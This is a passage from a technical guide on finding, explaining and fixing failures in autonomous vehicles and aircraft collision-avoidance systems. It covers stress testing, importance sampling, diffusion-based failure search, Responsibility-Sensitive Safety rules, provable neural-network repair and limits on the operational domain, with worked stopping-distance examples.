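Rain and darkness have no such term, because their effects on the margin add up. An engineer who had recorded the margin in separate tests of rain and darkness could have predicted the original collision: 16.1 − 12.3 − 15 = −11.2 m. An engineer who had recorded only "stopped" or "hit" would have seen two passes and suspected nothing. Recording how close the system came to failing makes single-parameter tests much more useful, although it would not have revealed the wet descent by day.

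Tests that change one parameter at a time cover a smaller share of the possible conditions as the number of parameters grows. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) represents the possible values of three parameters as a cube. Changing one parameter at a time from the centre can reach the faces of the cube but never its corners, where all three parameters are extreme together. With ten parameters, the largest sphere that fits inside the equivalent cube fills only 0.25% of its volume, and the tests cover only ten lines within that sphere.

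An engineer can test changes to several parameters together in a reasonable time by keeping most parameters at their values from the incident. With ten parameters and four values each, 30 scenes differ from the incident in one parameter, 405 in two and 3,240 in three. At a minute per run, one computer can test all of these in about 61 hours, while testing every combination would take almost two years. If 61 hours is still too long, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests fractional factorial designs, which run a structured subset of the combinations and can still estimate selected interactions between parameters. Covering arrays, which are more often used to test a finished fix, also reduce the number of runs by testing many pairs and triples of parameter values in each run.

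### Reducing the incident to what matters

The engineer can also remove things from the failing scene. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls this scenario simplification and defines it as finding a minimal set of vehicles, pedestrians and other entities with which the failure still occurs. It also includes shortening the recording to the frames relevant to the failure. The study found only 15 papers in total on debugging autonomous driving systems.

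The standard method, delta debugging, comes from ordinary software. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes the algorithm, which splits the list of circumstances in two and tests each half separately. If one half still produces the failure, the algorithm discards the other and repeats the process with the half that failed. If neither does, it leaves out one part at a time, and if none of those tests produces the failure, it splits the list more finely. It stops when removing any single remaining circumstance makes the failure disappear.

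Suppose the wet descent at night also includes a parked van, a cyclist, a road sign, a following car and a crosswind, none of which affects the outcome. The algorithm first tests half of these eight circumstances, say rain, the van, darkness and the cyclist. The vehicle still hits the object, so the algorithm discards the other half, including the slope. After ten more runs, only rain and darkness are left. The search takes 11 runs in total, although the eight circumstances have 256 possible subsets.

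The result is correct but incomplete, because rain and slope, or darkness and slope, would also have been enough to cause the failure. A different order in the list could have produced either pair. To find the others, the engineer can remove one condition of the first pair from the full scene and run the reduction again. The scene reduces to darkness and slope when rain is removed, and to rain and slope when darkness is removed. If the engineer then removes any two of the three conditions from the full scene, the vehicle stops every time, so there are no further sets to find. This assumes that adding a condition never prevents a failure, which can be false in traffic. For instance, a slow car ahead can keep the vehicle below the speed at which it would fail.

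Delta debugging also relies on a single run to determine whether a reduced scene still fails. Valle and colleagues instead used repeated runs and a statistical comparison. They tried this on a simulated lift dispatcher from the manufacturer Orona and on a small wheeled robot. In all six lift scenarios, the reduced test reproduced the failure more reliably than the original had. For the robot, the better of their two main algorithms reached a median of 100% on two circuits and over 80% on the third. Valle and colleagues suggest that random variation is less likely to change the course of a shorter test. If that also holds for road vehicles, which they did not test, every later step would take less work after reduction.

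Reduction can only remove conditions, so finding other conditions that matter requires a search. The original collision happened on a flat road, and reducing it could not have shown that slopes matter.

### Random sampling and searching for the worst case

The simplest search draws conditions at random, with the frequencies expected in service, and runs the simulator. This is *Monte Carlo* sampling. If a failure has probability p per run, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one hit therefore requires

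n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a failure has a probability of one in a million per run, it takes about three million random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At a minute each on one computer, those runs would take 5.7 years. A single hit gives only one example of the failure. Estimating its probability to within about 10% takes around 100 hits, which requires about 100 million runs.

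Optimisation is much faster. The engineer defines a score that falls as the system gets closer to failing, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and an algorithm adjusts the conditions to lower it. In the stopping example, a thorough search ends at the wet descent at night, where the vehicle overruns by 15.3 m. Searching again from another starting point finds the same failure, because the score doesn't measure whether a failure is new. In the flat, rainy city, that worst case makes up less than 2% of failing encounters, while the wet, flat road at night makes up about 90%.

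### Training an adversary to find likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the worst. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance xₜ in the simulator, such as the wind or what other drivers do. It receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ), where sₜ is the current state of the simulation and p is the assumed probability density of that disturbance. At the end, it receives a bonus R if the system has failed, or −d if it has not, where d measures how far the run was from failure.

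Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure has the highest total reward. The −d term helps the agent before it has found any failure, because it gives a near miss a higher reward than a wide miss.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and instructs them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near-collision in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, Monte Carlo sampling found none. They then grouped the near-collisions by hand and found that they rarely had a single cause. In some, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the instruction. In others, a pilot first moved against the instruction,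 or one aircraft was turning unusually fast.

In searches with three aircraft, the agent found near-collisions in which ACAS X told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The system coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each of the three had received conflicting messages from the other two. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem. No test with two aircraft could have revealed it, whatever weather or flight paths the tester tried.

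The same method can compare two versions of a system by rewarding the agent when one fails and the other doesn't. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters for each kind of failure, and found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor, TCAS, failed. An engineer could compare a patched vehicle with an unpatched one in the same way.

Like other optimisation methods, adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that are alike, because its reward has one best answer. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019) observed this similarity in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They added terms to the reward based on knowledge of driving, and found more varied failures for a vehicle meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. This approach requires the engineer to know in advance what kind of variety to reward.

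### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing produces examples of failure but doesn't estimate how often the system fails. *Importance sampling* can do both. The engineer draws conditions from a distribution q that makes failures common, and corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in service, and I(x) is 1 when the system fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure probability is

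P̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over n runs whose conditions come from q. A failure that q makes ten times too common counts for a tenth.

In the flat, rainy city, slopes occur in only 2% of encounters, so random sampling rarely tests them. Suppose the engineer instead gives rain, darkness and slope a 50% chance each. Each of the eight combinations then has probability 0.125, and 800 runs test each about 100 times. Half of the runs end in a collision. A wet, flat road at night has probability 0.0882 in the city, so a collision there counts as 0.0882/0.125, or 0.71, of a failure. A collision on the wet descent by day counts as 0.034. The weighted total divided by 800 is about 9.8%, which is the real failure rate in that city. Reweighting the same runs for the dry, hilly city gives an estimate of 14.3%.

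The correction works only if q includes every kind of condition in which the system can fail. If the engineer had based q on the original incident and left out slopes, the estimate for the hilly city would settle at 0.9%, and more runs would make it look more precise without correcting it. The ideal q would draw only failing conditions, in proportion to how often they occur, but writing it down requires already knowing the failure region. The *cross-entropy method* approximates the ideal q by repeatedly fitting a simple distribution to the samples that came closest to failure. A simple distribution may not fit a failure region that has several separate parts.

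### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simple distribution with a diffusion model that generates sequences of disturbances. A diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into something resembling its training data by removing the noise a little at a time.

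The method, DiFS, begins by drawing disturbances from p, simulating them and scoring each run by how far it stayed from failure. It trains the model on all these runs and their scores, and sets a threshold so that the worst 30% or 50% of them fall below it. The model then generates new disturbances for scores between the threshold and failure. DiFS simulates these and lowers the threshold. From this round on, it trains the model only on runs below the threshold, including those from earlier rounds. It stops when the threshold reaches failure. Because the model learns from many bad runs and not just the one closest to failure so far, it can search for several kinds of failure at once.

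Delecki and colleagues chose five problems on which they could afford to find the true failures by brute force.

| Test problem | Random quantities | Failure probability | Monte Carlo runs | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy | 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 0.0 days |
| Balancing a pendulum | 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 20 million | 3.5 days |
| Car crossing an intersection | 96 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 million | 4.2 days |
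| Lunar lander | 400 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 billion | 520 days |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 million | 4.7 days |

The figure for the toy problem looks like a mistake. The problem's failure region is simple enough to calculate the figure directly, which gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶.

DiFS was compared with adaptive stress testing and with a cross-entropy method that fits two bell-shaped distributions. Each method had the same number of simulations, which was 100,000 on the two largest problems. The measures included the share of each trained method's samples that failed and the share of true failures that had at least one of the method's samples close by.

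| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: true failures reached | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: true failures reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiFS | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Cross-entropy | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate, with nine in ten of its samples crashing or missing the pad, but those samples came near only 3% of the ways the lander really fails. A fix based on them could pass all of those tests and still leave nearly the whole failure region in place. Adaptive stress testing also found only a tiny part of the F-16's failures, but that result is less serious than it looks because Delecki and colleagues found no separate clusters among those failures that the method could have missed.

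### Results on a commercial truck

These test systems are far simpler than a commercial vehicle. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests both methods on a truck-driving system from Torc Robotics, which funded the work and employs some of the authors. In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

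| Method | Test runs | Collisions | Cloud cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

The comparison slightly favors the two search methods because it excludes the 1,000 training runs each had already used. Even with those included, both used fewer runs than Monte Carlo, which found no collisions, while both search methods found some. DiFS was much less successful than on the lander, but it also had about a hundredth of the training runs. Its collisions were more useful in one respect, since they required position errors that were far more probable under the assumed noise. Warner and colleagues also report that adaptive stress testing tended to find one pattern repeatedly, as it did on the simpler systems.

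Searching for failures in a realistic simulator is slow, while a faster, less realistic simulator may report failures that a more realistic one would not confirm. *SimFusion* (2026) uses both kinds of simulator, with a classifier trained on scenarios run in both. On Autoware, it took 62 seconds of computing per confirmed failure, including the time to collect training data, compared with 99 seconds for a method that uses a learned stand-in for the simulator. It also found the most varied failures overall, scoring 94% on the paper's measure of how many kinds of failure a search finds.

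*SPHINX* (2026) argues that generated scenes can be diverse and realistic and still miss the weaknesses of the driving policy under test, so variety alone may not help the person making the fix. It recommends starting from evidence of how that policy fails, which is a good reason to reduce and explain the incident before searching widely. Dawson and Fan alternate between searching for failures and repairing the system, which keeps that evidence current as the system changes.

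### Grouping failures by mechanism

A search can produce hundreds of collisions, and an engineer needs to know how many defects caused them. Grouping collisions by symptom is quick but can merge separate causes, as happened when Waymo's passes of school buses were counted together. Grouping them by conditions can also merge causes. For example, on a dry, flat road at night, one vehicle might hit an object because worn tyres lengthened its stopping distance, and another because its detector classified the object as a shadow.

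Warner and colleagues automated the grouping for their truck. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many long sequences by the few patterns in which they differ most, and then clustered the patterns. The collisions from adaptive stress testing fell into three groups. The engineers rebuilt a typical sequence of position errors for each group and replayed it, which reproduced collisions in every scenario they tried. This shows that the patterns are enough to cause a crash, but not that the three groups have different internal causes, because the clustering used only the errors fed into the software. The right clustering method can also depend on the system, as Valle and colleagues needed one method for lifts and another for their robot.

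The more direct test is to change something inside the system and see which failures disappear. In the example of the worn tyres and the shadow, lowering the speed to 12 m/s would prevent only the first collision, while giving the planner the object's true position would prevent only the second. Two failures prevented by different changes have different mechanisms, even if they look the same from outside.

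The tool that Feng, Ye and colleagues present in *ROCAS* (2024) automatically reruns an accident many times while altering both the software's settings and the physical scene, according to *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026). Feng and colleagues begin with a real case in which a Tesla braked hard because it recognised a stop sign on a roadside billboard. Changing the scene would show that the billboard matters, and changing the software could show which part of it let a picture of a sign trigger the brakes. Other parts may also be involved. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites a study of 221 robotics bugs in which failures often spanned several communicating components, even when the eventual repair was in a single file.

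It also helps to separate failures that the system could have avoided from those it couldn't. In four of the nine truck collisions that DiFS found, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Preventing those four would require earlier detection, a longer following distance or a lower speed. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### What the simulator leaves out

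A search can only find failures that the simulator can produce. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors, so none of their near-collisions could result from sensor noise. Their simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that pilots receive, which made sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft look more likely than they are. Warner and colleagues varied only the perceived position of one vehicle, not its speed or heading, and have yet to compare their results with real driving. A simulator without remote assistants could not have produced the January school-bus failure in Austin.

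The assumed distribution of conditions can also be wrong, and some of it may be guesswork. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) had no suitable data for some parameters and varied them across plausible ranges to see which affected safety. It also notes that traffic density and driving behaviour change over the years. Warner and colleagues avoided measuring their sensors by assuming the largest errors a specification would allow. They argue a sensor within the specification should then be at least as safe as the simulation suggests.

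That argument covers the size of the errors better than their pattern. Adaptive stress testing, as Lee and colleagues formulate it, treats the disturbance at each moment as independent of the last. Under that assumption, a sensor would almost never err in the same direction for a whole journey, but a badly aligned camera does. The lunar lander's two clusters of failures both came from steady offsets in its observed position and angle, and its failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ holds only if such offsets arise purely by chance. A lander with a misaligned sensor might miss the pad every time.

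A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence that none exist. When the agent found no near-collision in an encounter, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### What to write down before choosing a fix

The engineer should record every combination of conditions in which the system fails, how badly it fails and how often that combination occurs. For the stopping example, the record looks like this.

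| Failing combination | Overrun (m) | Share of failing encounters, flat and rainy city | Share of failing encounters, dry and hilly city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, night, flat | 11.2 | 90% | 6% |
| Wet, night, downhill | 15.3 | 2% | 4% |
| Wet, day, downhill | 0.3 | 4% | 10% |
| Dry, night, downhill | 0.1 | 4% | 80% |

Averaging over both cities would hide a difference in how the system fails. In the hilly city, most failures are slow collisions on dry descents at night, which a small reduction in speed would prevent. In the flat city, most are collisions at 9 m/s or more, which would take a much larger reduction to prevent.

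The record should also include a proposed mechanism for each failure and the rerun that supports it, with a separate entry for each failure not yet explained. It should give the replay's failure rate, the search method, the number of runs, the assumed distribution, and the simulator's known omissions. Without these details, a later reader cannot tell whether a condition passed or was never tested.

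Some of the failures should go to someone other than the fix's designer before work on the fix starts. Once the designer has seen them all, none can serve as held-out conditions to test the fix.

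## Fixing by rule, by editing the network or by limiting where the system operates

After recording the failing combinations, the engineer can fix the failures without retraining the whole system by adding a rule that constrains what the system does, editing the weights of a faulty neural network, or limiting operation to avoid the conditions in which the system fails.

### A speed rule for the stopping example

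Unlike the 12 m/s patch, a broader rule can limit speed to what the detection distance allows, whatever the conditions. Solving the stopping inequality for speed gives

v_max = a(√(0.25 + 2d/a) − 0.5), with a = g(μ − s)

where s is the downhill slope (0.05 on the descent), so a is the deceleration that the road allows. The vehicle drives at v_max or at its usual 15 m/s, whichever is lower.

| Failing combination | Speed under the patch (m/s) | Speed under the rule (m/s) |
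|---|---|---|
| Wet, night, flat | 12 | 12.2 |
| Wet, night, downhill | 12 | 11.5 |
| Wet, day, downhill | 15 | 14.9 |
| Dry, night, downhill | 15 | 14.9 |

In the other four combinations, the formula allows more than 15 m/s, so nothing changes. The rule therefore covers every combination in the model, and it lowers the vehicle's speed by only 1.7%, averaged over encounters in the flat, rainy city. The patch covers less but lowers speed by 1.8%, because it slows the vehicle slightly too much on flat roads. In the hilly city, the rule lowers speed by 0.4% and the patch by 0.3%, but the patch removes only 6% of failing encounters.

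This coverage depends on the vehicle estimating the friction coefficient μ correctly. If it mistakes a wet, flat road at night for a dry one, the rule allows 15 m/s and the original collision happens again. Smaller errors also matter because the rule leaves no distance to spare. If the vehicle estimates μ as 0.40 but it is 0.35, the vehicle overruns by 2.7 m at 12.2 m/s. The engineer could assume 0.30 on all wet roads, but the vehicle would then be limited to 10.7 m/s.

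The rule also omits brake wear. Suppose worn brakes can slow the vehicle at no more than 5.5 m/s², although a dry road would allow 6.9 m/s². Stopping distances on wet roads are unaffected, because the tyres reach their grip limit before the brakes reach theirs. But on a dry, flat road at night, the vehicle needs 28 m to stop and has only 25 m. None of the four original failures happened in those conditions, so rerunning them would not reveal the problem.

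An engineer can sometimes find such a gap before it causes a collision. The rule predicts a stopping distance for every hard stop, and a vehicle that repeatedly travels farther than predicted has a worn part or a wrong friction estimate. Comparing these distances doesn't help if the detector never reports the object.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules of this kind for traffic, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that demonstrating a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

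RSS sets a minimum distance from the car ahead:

d_min = max{0, v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)}

Here v_r is the speed of the following car, v_f is the speed of the car ahead, and ρ is the follower's response time. The follower's greatest acceleration is a, its weakest possible braking is b_r, and the hardest braking of the car ahead is b_f. The formula assumes that the follower accelerates at a throughout its response time and then brakes at b_r, while the car ahead brakes at b_f. If the object ahead is stationary and the follower doesn't accelerate, the formula reduces to the stopping distance used above.

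Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a car that is too close to another to carry out a prescribed response, such as braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a 2022 introduction by Hasuo, explains that, by a mathematical theorem, following the rules prevents collisions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives such theorems for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two approaching each other. RSS doesn't prescribe how a car should otherwise drive, so an engineer can in principle add it to an existing planner.

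Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee only that the car won't cause a crash, because, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out, a car boxed in by traffic cannot ensure that nobody hits it. They treat sensing errors separately and leave the parameter values to discussion with regulators.

Those values are the main difficulty. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined RSS in a joint project with Intel, whose test fleet was using it. It found that b_r depends on friction, slope, tyre tread and brake temperature, and that a turning car has less grip left for braking. The car ahead may also brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better tyres. Two cars on the same road can have different grip, for instance if the leader brakes on a cleared track through snow while the follower is on ice beside it.

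Assuming the worst for every parameter makes the rule unusable. For two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph), Koopman and colleagues calculate following distances from 1.4 m to 727 m, depending on how well each can brake. The distance is 40.5 m if the follower can brake at 0.6 g or better and the leader at no more than 1 g. If the follower might be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, it is 695 m. Other drivers would not tolerate gaps that long on a dry summer road.

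The original formula came with a proof, but it also had an error that no choice of values could correct. It compares only where the two vehicles come to rest, and they can collide before then. Suppose a car at 25 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² approaches a truck at 15 m/s that can brake at only 3 m/s². If the car takes half a second to respond and doesn't accelerate during that time, the formula requires a gap of 14.1 m. The car would need 18.6 m to avoid hitting the truck while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues added a condition for such cases.

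They address the problem of worst-case values by dividing the operational design domain into small parts, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry pavement and another icy hills. The engineer proves the rule for the worst values within each part, and the vehicle switches between parts as conditions change. The vehicle can still choose the wrong part, but the engineer can measure how often it does so separately from checking whether the rule is correct.

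### Editing a neural network with a guarantee

A rule constrains a system's actions from outside. When the fault lies inside a neural network, an engineer can sometimes use *provable repair*, which means editing the network's weights and proving that the edited network gives acceptable outputs on specified inputs.

Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their inputs divide into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. Changing a weight alters that function but also moves the boundaries between regions, so the effect is hard to calculate. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) avoid this problem by using two copies of the network. One copy stays unchanged and determines the boundaries. The other computes the output, and the engineer edits one of its layers. The output then changes in proportion to the edits.

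In their small example, a network N outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The repaired network N′ must output between −1 and −0.8 for the first input, and between −0.2 and 0 for the second. If x, y and z are the changes to three weights, then

N′(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5x
N′(1.5) = −1 − 1.5x + 1.5y + z

The smallest total change that meets both requirements is x = 0.6, y ≈ 1.13 and z = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a large network, a linear-programming solver finds the smallest change to the chosen layer, or proves that no change to that layer will work.

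The same calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. Within one linear region, a linear requirement that holds at every corner of a straight-edged shape also holds everywhere inside it, so the engineer only has to list the corners. For example, a line from a clear image of a digit to a foggy image of the same digit contains every intermediate amount of fog. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired 100 such lines by constraining 16,024 points.

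Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the need for a second copy and repaired much larger networks. Their method still lists corners, and the number of corners doubles with each additional input that can vary. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, instead calculate upper and lower bounds on each layer's output in terms of the new weights. The method solved all 423 problems in a benchmark where a network violated one stated property, each within 45 seconds.

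| Network | Parameters | Inputs with a guarantee | Result on other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, image recognition (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 727,626 | 752 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 points |
| Digit recognition (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 88,010 | 100 lines from clear to foggy digits | Accuracy on unseen foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 65.5% |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | 13,350 | 10 two-dimensional slices of the input space | 290 of 5,466 other known violations remained |
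| ResNet152, image recognition (Tao and colleagues) | 60.2 million | 50 foggy photographs | Accuracy on the same photographs with more or less fog rose by 19 points |
| TinyImageNet network (Tao and Thakur) | 51.9 million | Tiny variations of 50 foggy images | 51 of 200 versions with more or less fog were still wrong |

### What the guarantee leaves out

The solver receives requirements only for the specified inputs. Keeping the edit small makes large changes on other inputs less likely, but no requirement prevents them. The engineers corrected ResNet152's output on 50 photographs at one level of fog, but most of the benefit did not carry over to other levels, where they gained only 19 points on the same photographs.

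A repair can even be guaranteed to fix the specified failures yet fix no similar ones. Tao and colleagues also tried a lookup table, which stores the correct answers for the specified images and overrides the network when one of them appears. It satisfied the specification but corrected no other foggy digits. The repair method in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), which adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region, had the same result. Neither caused measured regressions, since accuracy on clear digits was unchanged. Both resemble a driving rule that applies only when every detail of the original incident matches.

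A provable edit is also not necessarily better than ordinary training on inputs the proof doesn't cover. In the digit experiment, one version of fine-tuning, which continues training on the failing cases, raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits to 79.5% and lost less accuracy on clear digits than the provable repair of the same network's last layer. But the results of fine-tuning depended heavily on the settings, and another version with a different learning rate did far worse on clear digits. Fine-tuning also offers no guarantee on the lines themselves.

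The strongest result comes from a network with few inputs. ACAS Xu receives five numbers describing an unmanned aircraft and an intruder, and advises the aircraft how to turn. Tao and colleagues divided its valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired the network on all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably satisfies five safety properties for every valid input, but it could still give poor advice that those properties don't forbid.

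Repairing only part of that space was riskier. Tao and colleagues repaired 24 small boxes around known violations, which also corrected all 169,625 violations they had found elsewhere. But about 1.7 million (0.6%) of the roughly 284 million points that had previously satisfied the properties now violated them.

A camera network has far too many inputs for the same treatment. When only 16 of the 784 pixels in an image of a digit could vary, the box of possible inputs had 65,536 corners and the repair took 13,193 seconds. Tao and Thakur's bounds avoid counting corners, but the engineer still has to state the property formally. That is easy for a rule such as "an advisory must never turn an aircraft towards a nearby intruder", but nobody can write down which sets of pixel values show a wet road at night, so the engineer has to settle for small variations of particular images.

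More recent work lets engineers specify a wider range of requirements. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) certifies that an edit removes one behaviour and preserves another over stated input regions. This addresses regressions directly, but only in networks with a single hidden layer. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), Tao and Thakur constrain how the output changes as the input changes, and they tried this on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Such a constraint might require that a speed controller never raise the speed as friction falls. Scale is still a difficulty, and *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) lists considerable overhead among the weaknesses of earlier methods.

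Gaps in an edited network are harder to notice than gaps in a rule. An engineer can read the stopping rule and see that it has no term for brake wear, but can't find a similar omission by reading the edited weights. The engineer can find the remaining failures only by testing inputs outside the guaranteed region.

### Limits on operation

A limit on operation excludes a condition from the operational design domain or restricts what the system may do under that condition. The system must recognise the condition and respond. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) describes two responses: continuing with reduced functions, or moving to a *minimal risk condition*, such as stopping in a safe place. A study by Lee and colleagues, cited in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), found that how the vehicle stops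 also matters. A car that responds to sudden fog by stopping in a fast lane creates a new hazard.

In the stopping example, limits cost much more than the speed rule.

| Fix | Failing encounters removed, flat city | Failing encounters removed, hilly city | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed rule | 100% | 100% | 1.7% of speed in the flat city, 0.4% in the hilly one |
| No driving when wet and dark | 91% | 10% | 9% of service in the flat city, 1.5% in the hilly one |
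| No driving at night | 96% | 90% | 30% of service in both |

A limit on operation can remove even failures that nobody has explained. A ban on night driving, for instance, would also prevent night collisions in which the detector mistakes a dark object for a shadow. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads during school-bus hours. That limit could likewise prevent failures without anyone explaining them, but it would mean about eight fewer hours of service a day.

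A speed limit restricts the system less than a ban does, but covers fewer causes of failure. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a new vehicle might stay below 20 km/h in many circumstances until engineers have validated higher speeds. At 20 km/h, the example vehicle needs 7.3 m to stop on a wet descent. On a flat road it could stop within 25 m even if friction fell to 0.08, so the limit leaves room for worn brakes, worn tyres and large errors in the friction estimate. If the vehicle never detects the object, the limit won't prevent a collision, but it will reduce the impact speed.

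All of this depends on the vehicle recognising the excluded condition. If it fails to detect rain on one wet night in ten, the ban on driving when it is wet and dark removes 82% of failing encounters in the flat city instead of 91%. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the steps for automated trucks that must not drive in heavy snow. The truck has to classify the snowfall correctly, determine that it has left its domain, and carry out the manoeuvre. The framework suggests tracking the share of snowfall that the truck fails to detect, which would show a weakness before it led to a crash.

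Some conditions are easier to recognise than others. A system needs only a clock to enforce a ban on night driving and a map to enforce a ban on freeways. Rain and ice are harder to recognise because they vary from one stretch of road to the next, while a weather service reports averages over a wider area. Koopman and colleagues note that the weather service also becomes safety-critical once the vehicle relies on it. Waymo's flooding restrictions relied on weather predictions of this kind.

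Limits set for the whole system also don't always match the range of data on which a learned component works, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. A detector might work in heavy rain under street lamps but fail in light rain without them. A limit on rainfall would then stop service in some safe conditions and allow it in some unsafe ones.

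### Choosing by what is known about the cause

When engineers know the cause and can express it in quantities that the system measures, a rule usually covers the most cases for the least effort. Waymo used such a rule, though one without numbers, when it gave staying still for a school bus priority over clearing the way. If the fault is in a network with only a few inputs, an edit proven to work for every possible input is a good alternative. If an edit to a camera network is guaranteed only on the recorded images, the proof doesn't show that it fixes the failure on other images.

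When the cause is only partly known, engineers need to combine a rule with a limit on where the system operates. Suppose the stopping inequality explains most collisions on wet nights, but a few happened at speeds from which the vehicle should have been able to stop. The engineer can apply the speed rule everywhere and suspend driving on wet nights until someone explains the remaining collisions. A study of the detector could then narrow the suspension to fewer conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) presents a method that learns a readable description of the conditions in which a detector works reliably. An engineer could use this description as a draft of the new operational design domain, though it can only reflect conditions that appeared in the data.

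When the cause of the failures is unknown, limiting where the system operates is the only one of the three fixes that an engineer can justify. The limit should exclude a condition common to all the known failures, and extend somewhat beyond the range in which they occurred. The system should detect that condition using a clock, a map or another source that doesn't share the suspected fault. If the failures have no condition in common, the engineer has to choose between a low speed everywhere and no service. The engineer can later lift the limit in parts, as with micro-ODDs, but months without an incident don't justify doing so, because the vehicles haven't been driving in the excluded condition. The evidence has to come from simulation, a test track or supervised driving.

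## Fixing by retraining on the failures found

Engineers who can't write a rule for a failure in a camera network can still collect recordings of the failure, label each with the correct output and continue training the network on them. This retraining needs examples of the failure but no explanation of it, so the engineers don't choose which features of the examples the network comes to depend on.

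### What the training loss leaves open

Training changes a network's weights w to lower the loss

L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(zᵢ), tᵢ)

where zᵢ is a recorded input, tᵢ the correct output for it, and ℓ a measure of the error in the network's output f_w(zᵢ). The sum covers only the n recorded examples. Many sets of weights can give a low loss on those examples and disagree about other inputs. Which set results depends on the starting weights, the network's structure and the training procedure.

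For example, suppose a very simple learned controller sets the stopping vehicle's speed to 15 m/s minus a weight for each condition present: rain, darkness and a van parked at the roadside. It has no input for slope, and all three weights start at zero. The only recording of the collision on the wet, flat road at night happens to include a van, and the engineer labels it with a target speed of 12 m/s. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its input, so all three weights rise to 1 m/s. The vehicle then passes the replay, but on the same wet road at night without the van, it drives at 13 m/s and needs 28.0 m to stop, with only 25 m available.

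The engineer can add more examples. The coverage figures below assume that no van is present.

| Training examples | Speed on a wet, flat road at night (m/s) | Speed in rain alone or darkness alone (m/s) | Coverage, flat and rainy city | Coverage, dry and hilly city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident | 13 | 14 | 9% | 90% |
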